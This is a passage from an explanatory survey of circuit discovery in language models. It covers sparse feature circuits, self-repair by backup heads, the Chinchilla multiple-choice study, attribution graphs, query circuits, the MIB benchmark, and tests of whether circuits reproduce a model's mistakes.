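Each v_i is a fixed direction, called a feature, and f_i is its strength, which is zero for most features on any one input. The vector b is constant, and the error ε is the part of x that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Each autoencoder has 64 times as many features as x has dimensions, so it can give separate directions to features that share neurons in superposition. Every feature and every error becomes a node. The method uses gradients to score the nodes, much as EAP-IG does, and keeps those that score above a threshold.

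The test was subject-verb agreement, such as preferring "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, while circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 nodes to explain half of it.

This comparison favours features, because an error node is a whole vector and can carry as much information as hundreds of neurons. The errors made up 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations, and the circuits lost much of their performance without the error nodes in the residual stream. In addition, the "neurons" were coordinates of the vectors that layers read and write, which need not be the hidden units inside an MLP block. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues, by contrast, that circuits of neurons can be small too.

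A circuit that can be labelled by hand may explain little of the model's performance. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues raised the threshold for keeping nodes until 86 were left. They could describe two routes through this circuit. One detects whether the subject is singular or plural and favours matching verbs, and the other carries that information past the end of the clause. But the circuit recovered only 21% of the model's performance.

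Editing the features gave more convincing evidence. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could use gender instead of profession to tell them apart. They found a circuit of 67 features and removed the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. On biographies balanced for gender and profession, the classifier's accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and its agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. Removing 55 neurons instead raised accuracy on profession only to 75.5%, even though the researchers chose those neurons using the balanced data.

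### Parts that compensate for each other

Superposition spreads one computation over many neurons, so a circuit made of neurons is large. Ablation can also miss parts of a circuit, because other parts may take over when one is ablated. Researchers call this self-repair, and GPT-2 small's backup heads do it in the name task.

Suppose one head adds 3 to the score of the right answer. A later head normally adds 1, but adds 3 if the earlier head is removed. The total is 4 with both heads and 3 without the earlier one. The earlier head has a direct effect of 3, the amount it writes directly to the output, but a total effect of only 1, the change in the score when it is removed. A search that removes one part at a time will therefore underestimate how much the earlier head contributes.

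Layer normalisation can have a similar effect without a backup head. Removing a part can shrink the residual stream, as in Drori's pruned circuits, and normalisation then strengthens the signal from the parts that remain.

A backup head may not belong in the circuit. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, point out that the compensation may result from the intervention and play no role in the intact model's computation. Researchers could describe the normal run without the backup head, but they would need to include it to predict what happens after an edit.

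### Multiple choice in a 70-billion-parameter model

Lieberum and colleagues studied Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model from 2022 that was far larger than the models in earlier circuit studies. It has 80 layers of 64 heads, or almost 40 million edges when counted as in the previous section. The researchers worked back from the output instead of searching every edge.

The model had to give the letter of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. If the final normalisation is held fixed, the logits are the sum of each component's contribution, so a single run per prompt is enough to measure every component's direct effect on them. Of the 5,200 attention heads and MLP blocks, 45 supplied 80% of the total positive effect. When the researchers replaced the activations of these 45 components with those from a question with a different correct answer, the model usually switched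 to that question's answer.

They pieced together a likely mechanism:

1. "Content gatherer" heads move information from the text of the right answer to the last token.
2. "Correct letter" heads use this information in their queries and attend to the matching letter.
3. These heads copy the letter to the output.

To find out what the queries and keys in step 2 represent, the researchers compressed them to three dimensions, which left performance on ordinary questions unchanged. They guessed that the three dimensions encoded a position in a list, such as "second item". If so, the compressed heads should also work when the labels are random letters such as O, E, B and P. With those labels, the heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss, so list position only partly explains what they compute, and some of what they use is specific to A, B, C and D.

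The model also spread the task across components that don't solve it alone. Some attention heads mostly attended to one fixed letter, whichever answer was correct. One such head usually can't choose the answer, but several together might. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. Lieberum and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that later layers might reduce overconfident scores. They did not explain how the model works out which answer is correct or identify most of the earlier circuit.

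A smaller model couldn't have served as a guide. The 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla chose the right letter 26% of the time, about chance, compared with 68% for the large one. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) offers more hope for using smaller models, but only on tasks they can already do. The consistency also may not extend to individual edges, since Bayat Makou and colleagues found that even repeated searches of the same model shared fewer edges as models grew.

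### Attribution graphs

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method they applied to a production model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its output is an attribution graph, which describes how the model arrives at its next token on one prompt. The method works on a trained replacement for part of the model:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder to reproduce the outputs of the MLP blocks. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one.
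2. Run the original model on the prompt, and record its attention patterns and the divisors in its layer normalisation.
3. Run the replacement with these values fixed. Add an error term wherever its output differs from the original's, so that the two match exactly on this prompt.
4. Calculate how much each active feature, token and error term contributes directly to each later feature and to the output. These contributions are the edges.
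5. Remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the output.

Fixing the attention and the divisors makes step 4 simple, because the input to each feature is then a sum. In the quote example, suppose a feature for double quotes has a strength of 3 at the opening quote. A head gives that position 90% of its attention, and each unit it carries forward adds 0.5 to a feature that favours a closing double quote. The edge between the two features then has a weight of 3 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.35. If an error term adds 0.4, the graph includes that amount without an explanation for it.

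The graph also can't explain the 90%. For Gao and colleagues' quote-closing circuit, an attribution graph would show the type of quote moving to the end of the string, but not how the attention head found the opening quote.

Circuit tracing produces readable nodes and a separate account of each prompt, and researchers don't have to write a task or guess an algorithm first. But it lacks a direct connection to the weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* argues that a transcoder computes with functions of a different form from the network's own. This makes it hard to tell which weights to edit, or how the model will behave on a different kind of text. A cross-layer feature can also write directly from layer 2 to layer 9, so the graph may show one step where the model takes several.

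Parameter decomposition avoids these problems, but the largest model it has fully decomposed has only 67 million parameters. For production models, researchers currently have to choose between a replacement model and a much coarser circuit.

### One prompt at a time, without a replacement

*Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) also explains single prompts, but with edges between the model's own heads and MLP blocks. Wu and Barez found that ordinary attribution works poorly on one prompt because accidental effects don't average out as they do over a dataset. On astronomy questions in Llama-3.2-1B, EAP-IG did no better than choosing edges at random until it included about 100,000 of the model's 386,713 edges.

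They therefore had another language model write nine paraphrases of each question. They ran EAP-IG on all ten versions, built a circuit from each and kept the one that best matched the model on the original question. The score was

1 − min( |m − c| / |m − m′|, 1 ).

Here m is the model's lead for the right option over the average wrong one, c is the circuit's lead, and m′ is the model's lead on a corrupted question. On one question, m was −0.04, c was 0.10 and m′ was −0.16. By the usual measure, (c − m′) / (m − m′), this circuit recovers more than 200% of the model's performance. The new score is 0, because c is further from m than m′ is.

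With 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the total, the best circuits scored about 0.6 on average on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. Plain EAP-IG needed about 200,000 edges to do as well. However, Wu and Barez chose each circuit by the same score they reported. If ten circuits had random scores between 0 and 1, the best would score 0.91 on average, even though a typical circuit would score 0.5. Testing each chosen circuit on a new paraphrase would show how much of the improvement is luck.

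Two results suggest that the circuits aren't entirely due to chance. For one prompt of the name task, all the 500-edge circuits compared shared 66 edges, far more than random choice would produce. In GPT-2 small, removing gender-related features found with the best circuit for each prompt reduced the model's gender bias by 0.063 from a starting value of 0.542, compared with 0.011 for the worst circuits, though both reductions were small.

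### Comparing searches by what their circuits do

Even when the true circuit is unknown, researchers can compare search methods by checking how well the circuits they find reproduce the model's behaviour. MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues that compared DAS with masks, also compares circuit searches this way. It covers the name task, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, in four models ranging in size from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1.

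For each circuit, the benchmark calculates the recovery

f = (circuit's score gap − empty circuit's gap) / (full model's gap − empty circuit's gap).

The parts outside the circuit take their values from a twin prompt. Each search must produce circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. One measure is the area under the curve of f against size, which rewards finding parts that help with the task. The other is the area between the curve and f = 1, which rewards matching the full model, so a circuit scores worse if it outperforms the model. The table gives results for the second measure, where 0 is best. The last column gives the AUC on a small network trained to contain a known circuit, where 1 is best.

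| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Names, Llama-3.1 | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 | Known circuit (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, varying the inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, varying each layer's activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Trained edge mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | not run | not run | 0.74 |
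| Ablating each edge in turn | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run | 0.28 |
| Attribution to nodes (with IG) | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

EAP-IG with varied inputs did best on average across tasks and models. The trained mask was competitive where it ran, but needed too much memory for the larger models. Ablating each edge in turn measures the exact effect of removing it, yet this method did badly on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest this was because the method was so slow that they gave it fewer prompts, and because the effects of single removals don't predict the effect of removing many edges together.

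These scores can rule out a search whose circuits reproduce the model no better than random edges do. They are weaker evidence of whether a search finds the right edges. The method with the best average score did worse than plain EAP and the trained mask on the known circuit, though this result comes from only one small network.

The scores also give little weight to small circuits, because the area is calculated over circuit size as a plain fraction of the model's edges. A search that recovers nothing with up to 5% of the edges and matches the model perfectly from 10% upwards would score about 0.07, close to the best in the table. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, 5% is nearly 80,000 edges, so a search can score well without finding any circuit that a person could read.

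### Reproducing the model's mistakes

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) split the prompts into those the full model gets right and those it gets wrong, then count how often the circuit gives the same answer as the model in each group. A circuit can't pass this test just by being good at the task, because it must also reproduce the model's mistakes.

GPT-2 small answered 884 of 100,000 generated name-task prompts incorrectly. The table shows the results for four circuits, with mean activations replacing the parts of the model outside each circuit.

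| Circuit | Size | Average score gap recovered | Agrees when the model is right | Agrees when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made by hand | 26 heads | 96% | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 117% | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 99% | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | about 264 edges | 149% | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The usual average hides this failure because GPT-2 small rarely makes mistakes. A program that always gave the right name would agree with the model on 99.1% of the prompts. The hand-made circuit agrees on about 98.8%, so by this measure it explains the model slightly worse than that program would.

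ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning all used a KL target, but their circuits still reproduced the model's mistakes less reliably than its right answers. The model got only about 1% of the search prompts wrong, so those prompts had little influence on the average divergence. Giving them half of the total weight raised ACDC's agreement with the model on mistakes from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered its agreement on right answers from 98.7% to 91.0%. Rarity doesn't fully explain the gap. On hard science questions, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 was wrong on 38% of the search prompts, yet a circuit with 1% of the model's edges reproduced 80.3% of its right answers and only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

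Mistakes may be close calls, which any small error in the circuit could reverse. To check this, Zhang and colleagues compared each mistake with a right answer where the model's top two choices were about as close as in the mistake. On the name task, the hand-made circuit still agreed with 94.9% of those right answers and only 14.8% of the mistakes. On some of the science questions, however, the difference shrank or disappeared because those circuits were unreliable on close calls in general.

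Zhang and colleagues then searched for nodes (attention heads at particular token positions) that were missing from the hand-made circuit and would restore the mistakes. On 26,000 new prompts, adding 63 of these nodes raised agreement on mistakes from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on right answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same kind typically raised agreement on mistakes to only 29%. A constant bias towards the repeated name raised it to 20%, so the added nodes did more than make the circuit wrong more often.

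Some of the added heads carry information about the object in the sentence. In "Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the answer should be "Sara", but the model says "Courtney". When Zhang and colleagues gave these heads the information for "snack" instead of "bone", the extended circuit switched to the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts whose mistakes it had newly reproduced. In 68 of these cases, the correction disappeared when they held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed. So the object can affect how well the S-inhibition heads stop the model from copying the repeated name, and the hand-made circuit leaves this influence out.

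Reproducing a model's mistakes is a necessary test of a circuit, but Zhang and colleagues don't claim that it is sufficient. The test can rule out a circuit that solves the task but leaves out what causes the model's mistakes. A circuit could still reach the same wrong answer by another route, so they also traced the added heads. Reproducing mistakes can also require a much larger circuit. The extended circuit has 89 nodes instead of 26, and it still misses a quarter of the mistakes.
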